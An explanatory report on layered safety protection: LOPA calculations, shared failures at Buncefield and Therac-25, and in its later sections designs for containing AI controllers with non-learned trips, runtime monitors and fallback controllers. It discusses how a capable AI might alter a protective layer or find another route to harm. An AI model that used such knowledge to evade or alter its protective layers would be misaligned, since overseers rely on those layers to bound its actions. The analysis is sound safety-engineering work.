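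A sensible response to that uncertainty is to claim less. If HEART gives one failure in 69 for the second person's check, the depot could claim only one failure in ten, which would still hold if the estimate were nearly seven times too optimistic. ONR accepts administrative measures more readily where the demands on them are lighter or the timescale is longer, and a modest claim for a slow, well-rehearsed task fits that description. A claim of one failure in 1,000 for a person acting alone under pressure would need evidence that nobody currently knows how to collect.

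## Counting both kinds by reliability, and the problem of shared failures

Many process-safety engineers would settle the argument between equipment and people by giving each safeguard, whatever its kind, credit for the effect the depot can show it has. A depot that claims one failure in ten for its operators' response to an alarm and one in a hundred for its automatic trip can use both figures in the same calculation. US nuclear regulators take a related approach called risk-informed regulation, though they weigh the calculated risk alongside defence in depth and safety margins.

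In *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, Rushton and Finch (2018) draw on their work consulting for companies that have to justify their safeguards. They still see a use for ranked lists because they bring the measures most likely to work into the discussion early. But they want the team to choose whatever reduces the risk effectively, whatever its rank. They warn against rejecting a low-ranked measure for fear that adopting it would look like admitting the site should have fitted a higher-ranked one.

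The credit given to a bund, for example, depends on the type of accident, not on the bund's high rank as a passive feature. The Process Safety Leadership Group, which brought together industry and regulators after Buncefield, allowed credit for a sound bund against pollution but none against an explosion (*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, 2009).

### Layer of protection analysis

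The group recommended layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed the method in the 1990s with companies including Dow, according to Chambers's *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (2020).

Analysts start with one accident, such as an overfill that leads to an explosion. They list the events that could start it and estimate how often each happens. They multiply each frequency by the PFD of every safeguard that could stop that event from causing the accident, and by the chance of any other condition required for the accident, such as calm weather that lets vapour collect. Then they add up the results and compare the total with a target. If the total is too high, they use the gap to work out how reliable an extra safeguard would have to be.

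A safeguard counts as a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

A protection layer must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. A high-level sensor with an alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which also needs a person who knows how to respond and a valve that person can close before the tank overflows. A written procedure is not a layer either, since it cannot detect rising petrol or shut a valve. It counts indirectly, by making the person more reliable.

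To be independent, a layer must not share a sensor, a person or a valve with another layer or with the event that started the problem. If the gauge sticks, an alarm that reads the same gauge gets no credit. If an operator forgets to stop the filling, analysts using the simplest version of the method give no credit for the same operator responding to the alarm. More detailed versions allow some sharing, but analysts must then study how each shared part could fail.

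A layer is auditable if someone can check that it still works. Technicians can test a switch. When a layer depends on people, the Process Safety Leadership Group asks for training records, observed exercises and some equivalent of a functional test. A field worker who sometimes glances at the tank may well catch an overfill, but the depot cannot claim much risk reduction from a check that nobody requires.

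The method also limits how much credit some safeguards can earn. The limits come from IEC 61511, the process-industry counterpart of IEC 61508.

| Safeguard or system | Best performance a depot can claim |
|---|---|
| Operator's response to an alarm from the ordinary control system | Fails 1 time in 10 |
| Automatic trip that does not meet IEC 61511 | Fails 1 time in 10 |
| Automatic trip that meets IEC 61511 | The PFD its SIL supports |
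| Ordinary control system, as a cause of demands | One dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years |

These limits are conventions, and a good crew may do better than one failure in ten. The limit on ordinary control systems applies even when a site's own records look better, because sites may change these systems with less scrutiny than they give safety systems. In the table, a person answering an alarm has the same maximum credit as a trip that does not meet the standard. Claiming more credit for the trip requires evidence.

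Process engineers still prefer equipment. Brazier (2025), in *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control*, notes that industry guidance favors automating a critical action over relying on even a "highly managed" alarm, whose reliability is assessed in much more detail than an ordinary alarm's.

### The overfill calculation

Suppose the normal control on filling fails once every ten years, the alarm response fails one time in 10 and the trip fails one time in 100. If the alarm response and the trip fail independently:

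0.1 demands a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overfills a year

That is 1 × 10⁻⁴, or one overfill every 10,000 years.

Now suppose the alarm and the trip read the same gauge, which fails on one demand in 200. The two safeguards still fail one time in 10 and one time in 100 overall, but those totals now include the gauge failures. The steps are easiest to follow over 10,000 demands:

1. The gauge fails on 10,000 / 200 = 50 demands, and both safeguards fail on all 50.
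2. The gauge works on the other 9,950.
3. The alarm response fails on 1,000 demands in total, so it fails on 1,000 − 50 = 950 of those where the gauge works.
4. The trip fails on 100 demands in total, so it fails on 100 − 50 = 50 of those where the gauge works.
5. If these remaining failures are independent, they coincide on 950 × 50 / 9,950 = 4.8 demands.
6. Both safeguards therefore fail on 50 + 4.8 = 54.8 demands in 10,000, a probability of 0.00548.
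7. At 0.1 demands a year, that gives 0.1 × 0.00548 = 0.000548 overfills a year.

The result is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ overfills a year, or one every 1,800 years. The tank overflows about five and a half times as often, although neither safeguard has become less reliable on its own.

More training would hardly help. If it halved staff failures to one in 20, both safeguards would fail on 52 demands in 10,000 instead of 55. Giving the trip its own gauge would cut the number to 10. A draft paper by UKOPA (2008), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, called for automatic overfill protection "physically and electrically separate and independent" from the tank gauge.

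Overfills become much more frequent if staff also use the shared gauge to control filling, because a stuck gauge can then start the overfill and disable both safeguards. If one demand in five begins this way, this cause alone produces 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 overfills a year, or one every 50 years.

### Several ways to start an overfill

Chambers, who works for HSE and helped to write the post-Buncefield guidance on LOPA, worked through a fuller example. Ships fill the tank 50 times a year, and each fill takes a day. Three layers protect it: the alarm response, a level check by a second worker and an automatic trip. Each fails one time in ten. He chose figures typical of the studies he had reviewed over 20 years, but HSE does not endorse them for use elsewhere.

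The last column below gives the number of overfills that his figures imply before ignition and weather come into the sum.

| Starting event | Times a year | Credit for the alarm response? | Overfills in 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low during a fill | 0.0137 | No | 14 |
| Staff line up the wrong tank | 0.25 | Yes | 25 |
| Staff miscalculate the free space | 0.25 | Yes | 25 |
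| Ship delivers too much | 0.25 | Yes | 25 |
| Tank valve fails to close during a fill | 0.0027 | No | 3 |

The gauge sticks far less often than people make mistakes, but it causes more than half as many overfills as any one of the mistakes, because a stuck gauge also keeps the alarm from sounding. Human errors still account for about four-fifths of all overfills. In this example, even a depot that relied entirely on equipment for protection would depend on people to limit how often that equipment has to act.

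Chambers multiplied the total by 0.8 for the chance of delayed ignition and by 0.03 for the chance of calm weather. That gives about 2.2 explosions in 100,000 years, against a target of one in 10 million years. To meet the target, the depot would need another safeguard with a PFD of about 0.0046, in the SIL 2 band. An analyst who looked only at the worst single cause would specify a PFD of 0.017, in the SIL 1 band, and explosions would be nearly four times as frequent as the target allows.

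The example probably overstates the combined protection, because the second worker stops the filling by setting off the automatic trip, so a jammed valve in the trip would defeat both layers. If jammed valves caused half of the trip's failures, the two layers would fail together on about 5% of demands, whereas multiplying their PFDs gives 1%.

HSE found similar problems when it reviewed real studies from fuel depots. Analysts treated dependence inconsistently. Some split a starting event into several steps and assumed that each step failed independently, which could make the event look unrealistically rare. Analysts tested how sensitive the result was to its inputs in only one study, and they varied just one input. Most of the consultants nevertheless recommended high-integrity overfill protection, which the reviewers thought sensible given the weaknesses they had found.

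### Two separate devices at Buncefield

Tank 912's high-level switch was designed to work independently of its gauge, so an analyst could have multiplied the two devices' failure rates. But both devices were in poor condition by the night of the overfill.

The gauge stuck 14 times, or about once a week, between 31 August and 11 December 2005, according to the COMAH Competent Authority. That is more than 500 times the lowest failure rate that a depot may claim for an ordinary control system, though the gauge would not have endangered the tank every time it stuck. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never found the cause. The depot's defect log did not record the 14 failures, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

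TAV Engineering built the switch to detect either a high or a low level, so its test lever could move up or down. On a tank that needed only high-level protection, the lower position only disabled the switch, and the padlock kept the lever out of it. TAV did not make this clear to Motherwell, Motherwell did not ask for the information it needed, and the depot did not check what either company had done. The depot's own safety report called for a formal review whenever staff replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out when Motherwell fitted the switch in July 2004.

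The depot had also tolerated missing protection before. Its staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, yet they kept using the tank for nearly three months before a new switch arrived. A busy neighbouring tank was used without a working switch for at least nine months.

Staff had little chance of making up for these faults. They could fully view only one tank at a time on their single screen, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. After a poor shift handover, they were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. The screen had an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it to the system. Some supervisors worked up to 84 hours in seven days.

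The investigators pointed out that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the depot more dependent on the other. Managers did not examine the two problems together, though one supervisor came close when he asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable.

The two devices shared no sensor, but they had the same contractor, fault log and management. Rushton and Finch describe management failure as the usual common cause when the barriers at a well-designed plant fail. LOPA deals well with a shared gauge, which an analyst can find on a drawing, but drawings don't show periods of neglect.

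The earlier calculation can be adapted to show roughly how much neglect matters. Suppose the alarm response and the trip have separate gauges and the same overall failure rates as before, but the depot is badly run during 100 of the 10,000 demands. Each safeguard fails half the time during those 100 demands, so both fail on about 25. Over the other 9,900, both fail about five times. The tank therefore overflows about 30 times, compared with 10 if the safeguards were fully independent. These figures are invented, but they show how neglect during 1% of demands could triple the number of overfills.

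Reviewers still disagree about how bad the depot's written rules were. Brazier considers the operating limits well known and understood, and faults the procedures mainly for covering one transfer at a time when staff had to manage several. The COMAH Competent Authority gave the procedures much less credit as a safeguard, concluding that there was "no tank filling system worth its name". It found that supervisors used the alarms in their own ways and sometimes let the level rise past the highest gauge alarm.

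### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam if the machine's parts were in the wrong position. The manufacturer left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the same protection. In one type of accident, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software did not register part of the change, and the machine could then fire a beam far too strong for the treatment.

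The screen showed only a cryptic error number. Operators saw harmless faults so often that they had become less cautious and got used to pressing a key to continue. At least one patient received a second dose that way, and more caution might have limited the harm.

The Therac-20 turned out to have the same software fault. On that machine the interlocks stopped the beam and the fault caused little more than blown fuses, so nobody had recognised the danger. The older machines' safe record was therefore weak evidence of the software's safety, because the hardware had been preventing its faults from causing harm. A LOPA that credited the software with that record would have counted the interlocks' success twice.

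The case compares two engineered features, software and interlocks, rather than equipment and people. It is evidence against treating every automatic safeguard as equally good, and against removing one layer because another appears never to have failed. The manufacturer's later corrections included an independent hardware circuit to shut off the beam.

### Barriers at the Large Hadron Collider

Technical and procedural barriers can depend on each other by design. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how this works at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator in a 26.7 km tunnel near Geneva. Its beams and magnets store enough energy to wreck equipment, and the helium that cools the magnets could leak and displace the oxygen in the tunnel.

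An access system makes the rules on who may go underground depend on the state of the accelerator. A circulating beam and an open tunnel door are each normal, but not together. Sakharov therefore defines safety over combinations of conditions, including magnet currents, oxygen levels, access and the arrangement of the detectors. In his account, separate limits on each quantity are generally not enough, because shared causes, human actions and the system's history can all matter.

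He applies the same idea to the transitions between states. The machine may be safe both while running and while open for maintenance, but still need protection during the change. For example, a routine test could leave the Buncefield switch disabled.

Some of the collider's barriers are deliberately kept separate. ATLAS, one of its large experiments, has a dedicated safety system that can put equipment into a safe state whatever the ordinary control system is doing. The post-Buncefield recommendation was to separate a trip from a tank gauge in the same way.

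On 19 September 2008, an electrical fault during tests of CERN's Large Hadron Collider caused an arc that damaged the machine and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The helium flowed out much faster than in the worst credible accident considered in an earlier risk analysis. CERN then changed its protective measures and commissioned new studies of the safety of people underground. The accident exposed a different kind of dependence between safeguards. If relief valves and access rules are both based on one estimate of the worst leak, an error in that estimate can weaken both, even when every valve works and everyone follows the rules.

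Sakharov offers his framework to describe such links, not to replace detailed hazard analysis. An engineer would still need failure data to decide how much credit to deduct.

### A weaker ranking, or neglected upkeep?

Defenders of engineered protection can point out that the repairs after Buncefield and the Therac-25 accidents relied mainly on better equipment, rather than on asking people to be more careful. After Buncefield, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below its working position, so the switch no longer relied on someone replacing a padlock. The Therac-25 got a hardware shut-off.

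They can also argue that neglect usually damages procedures more than engineered features. Rushton and Finch think higher-ranked measures are generally less vulnerable to management failures, and they consider this the most important advantage of a high rank. A wall needs less attention than an automatic trip, and a trip may need less than a crew that has to get every fill right.

A failure caused by neglected upkeep still belongs in the count, because a trip depends on the people who test and maintain it. If technicians leave one trip in a hundred disabled, that alone gives a PFD of 0.01, however good the hardware is. The depot should either include such errors in its reliability claim or redesign the trip so that they cannot happen.

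The cases therefore weaken the assumption that equipment and people fail independently more than they weaken the preference for equipment. The Buncefield accident, in which the switch and the procedures both failed, is a reason to distrust any calculation that multiplies the two failure rates, unless someone has checked who looks after both. It is not a reason to rank procedures above the switch, since the procedures failed too.

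Better data could show how large the problem is, but accident reports alone will not provide that data. For example, the Energy Institute's *Atmospheric pressure above-ground storage tank loss of containment incidents involving petroleum* (2017) deals with tanks that lost their contents. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would also need to know how often a safeguard worked and no petrol escaped.

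Waiting for real demands would take too long. A thousand tanks, each with one demand every ten years, would produce 1,000 demands in a decade. On the earlier figures, independent safeguards would fail together about once in that time and safeguards with a shared gauge five or six times, a difference that chance could obscure.

Depots could learn faster by testing the trip and holding an unannounced alarm drill on the same day. If each of the same thousand tanks had one paired test a year, there would be 10,000 results in a decade. Based on the earlier examples, about 10 would be double failures if the safeguards are independent, 30 with occasional neglect and 55 with a shared gauge. A switch like the one on Tank 912 could pass every year unless the tests started at the gauge itself and inspectors recorded the condition of the equipment before anyone touched it and again after the technicians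 left.

Comparing well-run and badly run depots would then test the ranking. If trips lost less reliability than alarm responses at the badly run depots, the engineered-first view would gain support it now mostly lacks. If trips lost more, perhaps because their faults stayed hidden between tests, operators of depots with weak maintenance would have reason to trust their trips less than the ranking suggests.

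## The case for non-learned protection around AI

A depot could let an AI system control the filling of its tanks, choosing when to open each valve and how fast to run the pumps. On one view, the depot should treat the AI like any other controller it can't fully trust, letting it do the work but basing the safety claim on conventional protection around it. An automatic trip that shuts the inlet valve at a fixed level will stop an overfill whether a person, an ordinary controller or an AI caused it.

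In a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) lean toward non-learned protection around AI. They define AI as technologies that learn from data or experience. They report that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, so its integrity may have to come from the arrangement of the parts around it. An analyst at the depot would likewise have no failure rate for the AI to enter in a layer of protection analysis.

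The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious its failure could be and how independently it acts. The tank examples in this table are invented.

| | Failure has little or no effect on safety | Failure could significantly affect safety |
|---|---|---|
| The AI informs people or works with them | Region 1: forecasts fuel sales | Region 3: helps to plan maintenance of the trip |
| The AI acts with little or no human involvement | Region 2: runs the heating in the depot's offices | Region 4: controls the filling of a tank |

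In region 3, somebody has time to check the AI's output before using it, but in region 4 there may not be time. Either the AI then has to work properly or something more robust has to deal with its failures. The regulators suggest using "the simplest possible technology in conjunction with AI" to stop unknown failures from causing harm. They add that if conventional systems limit the AI's inputs and outputs, people may be able to trust the whole arrangement without having to trust the AI.

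The paper proposes this cautiously. It says that some failures may have consequences so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify, and that in some applications conventional technology can't intervene effectively. Its disclaimer states that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

### What counts as non-learned

A protective layer is non-learned if people wrote its rules and can check each rule against the reason for it. At the depot, such a layer might include:

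- an interlock that keeps the inlet valve shut while the trip is out of service
- a limit, such as a mechanical stop that prevents the valve from opening beyond a set flow
- a fixed permission rule that lets the AI send commands to the filling valve but not change the trip's settings

A system is non-learned, in the sense used here, if people wrote its rules, even if it is called AI. Adelard, a safety consultancy, classifies expert systems as a branch of AI even though people curate their rules, in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, a research report that ONR commissioned and published in April 2026. Such expert systems would still be non-learned. A neural network would count as learned even if it never changed after training, because nobody wrote the rules it applies.

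A rule can also be based on data without being learned. For example, an engineer might measure how long a valve takes to operate and use the result to set the trip point. The engineer can write down the reason for that setting, and a colleague can check the calculation.

Non-learned protection excludes trained classifiers and monitors. For example, the depot might train one network to spot spills on camera and another to warn when the filling AI receives inputs unlike its training data. Adelard explains that the second network also has to depend on that data, so assessors face many of the same problems with it as with the AI. A network may also give a confidence value with each answer, but Adelard warns against treating that value as a probability or using it to calculate reliability.

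Adding more learned monitors may help less than simple calculations suggest, because their errors may not be independent. An earlier Adelard report for ONR, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), calculates that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But the report also discusses a test of video-tracking software that lost about 22% of objects for most of the time they appeared. That was not much less than the share the detector missed in single images, which suggested that it kept missing the same objects from one image to the next. Detectors have changed a great deal since 2021, but anyone who relies on such a vote still has to show that the errors are independent.

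A learned monitor can still be worth having. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report to ONR, considers using a simpler, more explainable AI to veto the main one where conventional equipment can't check its output. The depot could fit a spill-detecting camera as an extra precaution without claiming any safety benefit from it in the safety case.

### Setting the trip point

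In this example with invented figures, the pipeline can deliver at most 2 cubic metres of petrol a minute. Once petrol reaches the trip level, the trip takes up to 3 minutes to detect it and close the valve, and its gauge may be wrong by up to 1 cubic metre.

Petrol that arrives while the valve is closing: 2 × 3 = 6 cubic metres

Space needed, with gauge error: 6 + 1 = 7 cubic metres

The trip must therefore act when the gauge shows 7 cubic metres of space below the brim. This is slightly cautious, because the flow falls as the valve closes. The next table shows how different behaviour by the AI would affect that space if the gauge overstates it by the full cubic metre.

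| What the AI does once petrol reaches the trip level | Petrol that enters before the valve closes | Space left below the brim |
|---|---|---|
| Stops filling at once | 0 | 6 |
| Slows to 0.5 cubic metres a minute | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Opens and shuts its valve at random | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Keeps filling at the maximum rate | 6 | 0 |

The tank doesn't overflow, whether the AI has misread the level, learned the wrong lesson in training or received a false instruction from an intruder. If the AI's request produces a flow of q cubic metres a minute, the space needed is 3q + 1 cubic metres. Even if nobody can predict q, the pipeline keeps it at 2 or below, so the space needed can never exceed 7 cubic metres. The engineer doesn't have to predict the AI's behaviour because the calculation assumes the highest flow it could cause.

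Adelard calls this kind of argument "tolerance of AI failure". The assessor shows that the system is safe for every output the AI could produce, without having to work out which outputs are correct. Something other than the AI must set the bounds, such as software that caps a value or a valve that physically limits flow. Adelard expects the argument to work only where the range of outputs is simple or physical constraints apply.

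The depot must also ensure that the AI can't change any number in the calculation. If the AI could open a second inlet of the same size, the maximum flow would be 4 cubic metres a minute and the trip would need 13 cubic metres of space. If the trip's closing signal passed through the AI's own controller, the AI could delay it beyond 3 minutes. The trip therefore needs its own sensor and valve, and the AI must be unable to change its settings.

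If these conditions hold, the developers can retrain the AI without redoing the calculation. This is a considerable advantage because, according to Adelard, changing a machine-learning system's training data or model alters its behaviour in ways nobody can feasibly predict, and may add errors that seem unrelated to the change. The developers would still have to test whether the new version fills tanks well, but the trip point would stay at 7 cubic metres unless the pipeline's maximum flow changed.

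In return, the depot gives up some storage. If the AI always slowed the flow to 0.5 cubic metres a minute near the top, 2.5 cubic metres of empty space would be enough and the tank could hold another 4.5. But the safety claim would then depend on the AI, and a single failure to slow the flow could spill up to 4.5 cubic metres. A fixed interlock could enforce the slower flow instead, but the depot would have to show that the interlock was reliable enough.

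The sum doesn't give the depot a reason to use AI, either. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be safe behind suitable bounds. To meet the ALARP test, the depot still has to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional controller, perhaps because it leads to fewer rushed deliveries.

### How often the trip has to act

The AI can still affect how often the trip has to work. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The AI has no direct connection to the reactor, but if less maintenance makes the turbine trip more often, the reactor will also trip more often, which puts unnecessary demands on its safety systems.

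This could matter a lot at the tank. On the earlier figures, wear disables a single-channel trip about once every 57 years, and the failure stays hidden until the next yearly test or until petrol next reaches the trip level. If petrol reaches that level once every ten years, the tank overflows about once every 1,140 years.

Now suppose the AI fills the tank to the trip level on every delivery. Any hidden failure of the trip will cause an overfill at the next delivery, before a yearly test is likely to find it. The tank will then overflow about as often as the trip fails, or once in 57 years, 20 times as often as before.

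Even this bad case has a limit that doesn't depend on the AI, provided that the trip fails only through random wear and that staff repair it after each failure. An engineer who can't estimate how often the AI will make mistakes could assume a mistake on every delivery and buy a trip reliable enough to handle that. A cheaper option might be another fixed rule that removes the AI's control of filling after the trip acts once and restores it only after an investigation.

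### The monitor and the fallback

Shutting the valve works well for a petrol tank because the tank is safe once petrol stops coming in. An aircraft can't simply stop, so for systems like it, engineers keep a simple controller on standby and put a monitor between the AI and the equipment.

The same design also fits the tank, where it could work like this:

1. The AI proposes a command, such as filling at 2 cubic metres a minute for the next minute.
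2. The monitor reads the level from its own sensor and calculates where the command would leave the tank.
3. The monitor tests whether the simple controller could still reach a safe state if it took over at the end of that minute.
4. If it could, the command goes through, and the cycle starts again a minute later.
5. If it couldn't, the monitor blocks the command and switches control to the simple controller, which closes the valve.

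In the example, the command would use 2 cubic metres of space, closing the valve could use another 6, and the gauge error adds 1. The monitor therefore lets the command through only if the gauge shows at least 9 cubic metres. At 8.5, it blocks the command. A more permissive design could let the AI try again, and a request for 1 cubic metre a minute would pass because it needs only 8 cubic metres of space.

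The monitor has to predict whether the tank will overflow, because a spill can become unavoidable before it starts. If petrol is arriving at full speed and only 5 cubic metres of space are left, the valve may not close in time.

Adelard notes that a conventional system is unlikely to be able to work out the correct output for an AI, because if it could, the operator would probably use it instead of the AI. But the monitor here only has to check whether the fallback would still work, which is much easier than finding the best way to fill the tank. Engineers can therefore put simple rules in charge of an AI that performs far better than those rules could.

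The safety claim now depends on the monitor, its sensor, the switch and the simple controller, so each needs the evidence that assessors would want for any engineered feature. A fault in the monitor could let every bad command through.

Adelard divides monitors into three kinds. Environment monitors check that conditions and inputs are within the range the designers intended. Health monitors check for signs of trouble inside the AI, and behaviour monitors check its outputs against fixed bounds. The tank's monitor is mainly a behaviour monitor, which is the easiest kind to build from written rules, since a health monitor usually depends on the AI's internal values.

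Adelard also separates the region where the system is safe from the region where it is known to work well, and wants normal operation to stay inside both. The AI might fill the tank smoothly in summer but open and shut the valve erratically in a hard frost, which its training data did not include. If the water were still well below the brim, the AI would be working badly but safely. A level sensor can detect when the tank reaches the edge of the safe region, but not when the AI stops working well.

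Adelard thinks the fallback for most AI systems will probably be a person, because no conventional system could take over the AI's job. The tank avoids this problem because its fallback only has to stop the filling, not finish the delivery. Tighter bounds also reduce what the operator gains from the AI. A monitor that required 50 cubic metres of empty space would be very safe, but it would leave much of the tank unused.

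### From Simplex to a reactor

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in 2001 as the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches from a high-performance but unverified controller to a simpler, verified one when the system nears the limits of safe operation. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that applied the idea to aircraft flight control in 2020 and to spacecraft in 2024 and 2025, where engineers call it runtime assurance.

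The standards body ASTM International turned the approach into a voluntary practice for aviation, F3269, which it first issued for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised in 2021. The practice covers aircraft functions, such as AI, that are too complex to assure by the usual methods.

In its 2021 report, Adelard adapted an aviation design of this kind for AI. It also mentioned the reverse arrangement, in which an AI that has learned difficult manoeuvres takes over from conventional controls (ONR's 2021 report gives aircraft as the example). The case for non-learned protection doesn't extend to that arrangement, because the AI, rather than the fixed layer, has final control.

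Grosvenor and colleagues work for MSBAI, the American company that builds GURU, a system of cooperating AI agents for engineering and operations. They propose using GURU to help control a transportable nuclear reactor with a thermal power of about 100 kilowatts. Operators would regulate the reactor's power by turning control drums, which absorb neutrons on one side and reflect them on the other.

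In the proposed design, learned models suggest how to turn the drums. A second stage compares the reactor's predicted and actual states, and demotes the suggestion if they differ too much. A third stage then runs about 100 variations of the action through a simplified but validated physics model, and blocks the action if it would break a fixed limit, such as the maximum fuel temperature. If the reactor leaves its safe envelope, a conventional protection system takes over and alerts the human supervisor.

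Only the physics check and the conventional protection are non-learned. The second stage uses a learned model's prediction errors, so an assessor could treat it as a useful filter but should not base the safety claim on it.

Grosvenor and colleagues are open about how much of this exists.

| Part of the reactor work | What the company has shown |
|---|---|
| Detailed physics model | Came within 0.06% of a measured value for how well a test reactor sustained its chain reaction |
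| Controller that uses simplified physics | Followed power targets in a simulation |
| Learned fault detector | Responded to artificial disturbances added to reference operating data |
| Physics check that blocks unsafe commands | Design only; the company calls it a research target |

Nobody has tested whether the physics model could stop a bad command in time, although that is what matters most for safety. The benchmark result supports the model, but it came from a different type of reactor.

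The company also tested fixed rules in an earlier version of GURU, in which agents prepared the grids that engineers use to simulate airflow around aircraft. When the researchers switched off the rules, a measure of how well the grids captured the air next to the surface fell from 98% to 85% across 312 aircraft surfaces. This shows that the rules improved the engineering, but the test did not measure whether they prevent accidents.

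In a simulation of teams of aircraft, the designers penalized the controller for letting aircraft get too close but did not prevent it from doing so. Such a penalty is not a protective layer, because the controller can accept it in exchange for progress on other goals. Grosvenor and colleagues explain that collisions could therefore become more common even as the teams got better at reaching their targets. They now want to make separation a hard limit with an independent check.

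Even if MSBAI builds the reactor's physics check, the check will be much harder to assess than a level switch. All 100 variations would use the same physics model, so an effect missing from that model would be missing from every variation. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a learned controller's average accuracy can't support a safety case, partly because nobody can reliably quantify the chance of a systematic software fault. The physics check would have the same problem because it would also be software. An assessor might reasonably base most of the safety claim on the conventional protection behind the check.

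### What regulators are ready to consider

International guidance also includes conventional protection around AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers putting AI inside a safety function, using AI to design one, and using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls. The tank's trip is an example of the last. TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, so a depot could not comply with it as it does with IEC 61511.

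Adelard recommends that the British nuclear industry introduce AI in stages, beginning with uses that pose minimal risk to safety. In the next stage, AI would perform safety-related functions within hard limits, with conventional monitors able to catch most of its failures. Adelard also advises the regulator, ONR, to develop and try out its methods on systems with limited control before turning to fully autonomous ones. Adelard still lists how much monitors and guards can reduce the risk as a research question. Both of its 2026 reports are advice to ONR and don't commit the regulator to accepting any design.

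ONR has also explored practical uses of AI with companies including Sellafield and Rolls-Royce Submarines. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and industry discussed using AI image analysis to find defects in components and to sort waste. They found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, though ONR stresses that the report is not a formal regulatory position.

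The project found that the wider system often needs protection in case the AI fails. In some of the uses discussed, other steps in the work already provided part of that protection, so safety depended less on the AI. Both applications used AI trained on labelled examples for a single task, and people can check that kind of AI more easily than a general-purpose system. The project therefore provides little direct evidence about protecting a plant from an AI that operates its valves.

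Responding to Adelard's research in the same report, ONR accepts that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure AI where failure would have significant consequences. But it now sees "indications" that suitable architecture may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

ONR suggests starting with stringent controls when an AI's reliability is very uncertain, and relaxing any that experience shows to be unnecessarily onerous. But ten years without an overfill at the depot might mean either that the AI fills tanks well or that the trip has been catching its mistakes, as the Therac-20's interlocks did for that machine's software. To tell which, the depot would need to record every time the trip acted and every command the monitor blocked.

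## Whether a fixed layer can bound an AI system whose behaviour cannot be specified

A trip can protect a petrol tank from anything an AI does to the filling valve, but a petrol tank is easy to protect this way. The level is simple to measure, closing a valve makes the tank safe, and petrol arrives only through pipes. All three conditions may be absent when an AI drives a robot or works on a computer network.

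A fixed layer can bound an AI only if four conditions hold:

- The harm gives a sign that the layer can measure, early enough to prevent it.
- The layer can bring the system to a safe state in the time left.
- Every route to the harm passes through the layer.
- The AI cannot alter the layer, its settings or anything else it depends on.

At the tank, an engineer can check these conditions with drawings and tests, and retraining the AI doesn't change the results. On a computer network, whether the AI can find another route or alter the layer depends partly on its skill. A layer that contained one version of the AI may therefore fail to contain a more capable version, even if the layer itself hasn't been changed.

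### A physical process

When the harm is overfilling, a tank with a separate trip meets all four conditions, but it doesn't meet them for every harm the AI could cause at the depot. If the AI sends petrol into a diesel tank, the level can look normal while the fuel becomes dangerous to use. To prevent that, designers need another fixed rule, such as an interlock between the petrol line and the diesel tanks, and they can write such a rule only for a harm they have thought of.

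More complicated processes also give the AI more settings to combine. Adelard would let an AI adjust control settings within fixed ranges if the operator can show that every combination is safe. Some combinations may be dangerous even when each setting is within its range, such as a high feed rate with slow stirring in a chemical reactor. If each setting has ten possible values, three settings give 1,000 combinations to check and ten settings give ten billion.

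A trip that measures something close to the harm avoids much of this checking. A temperature trip, for example, can detect that a reactor is overheating whichever combination caused it. But some reactions speed up as they get hotter, so the trip has to act while the cooling system can still keep up.

### A mobile robot

For vehicles and robots, Adelard's examples of fixed limits include geofencing, which uses location tracking to keep a vehicle within a permitted area. The distance from the boundary at which the protective layer must react is calculated much like the trip point. Suppose a robot moves at up to 2 metres a second, its protective layer takes half a second to react, and its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres a second every second. At full speed, it travels 1 metre before the brakes act and another metre before it stops. If its measured position may be wrong by half a metre, the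 layer must start to react 2.5 metres before the boundary.

The AI's choice of route doesn't matter here, but people can walk into the area. The robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers 2.25 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to start reacting while the person is still at least 4.25 metres away. If the robot moved at a quarter of the speed, 1.4 metres would be enough, but each trip would take four times as long.

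A sensor that measures distance can do this without a learned model that recognises people, though it will also stop the robot for cardboard boxes. Adelard also suggests changing the surroundings to suit the equipment. It is hard to write a rule that decides whether a camera image is clear enough for an AI to interpret, but a site can install more lamps and monitor the light level.

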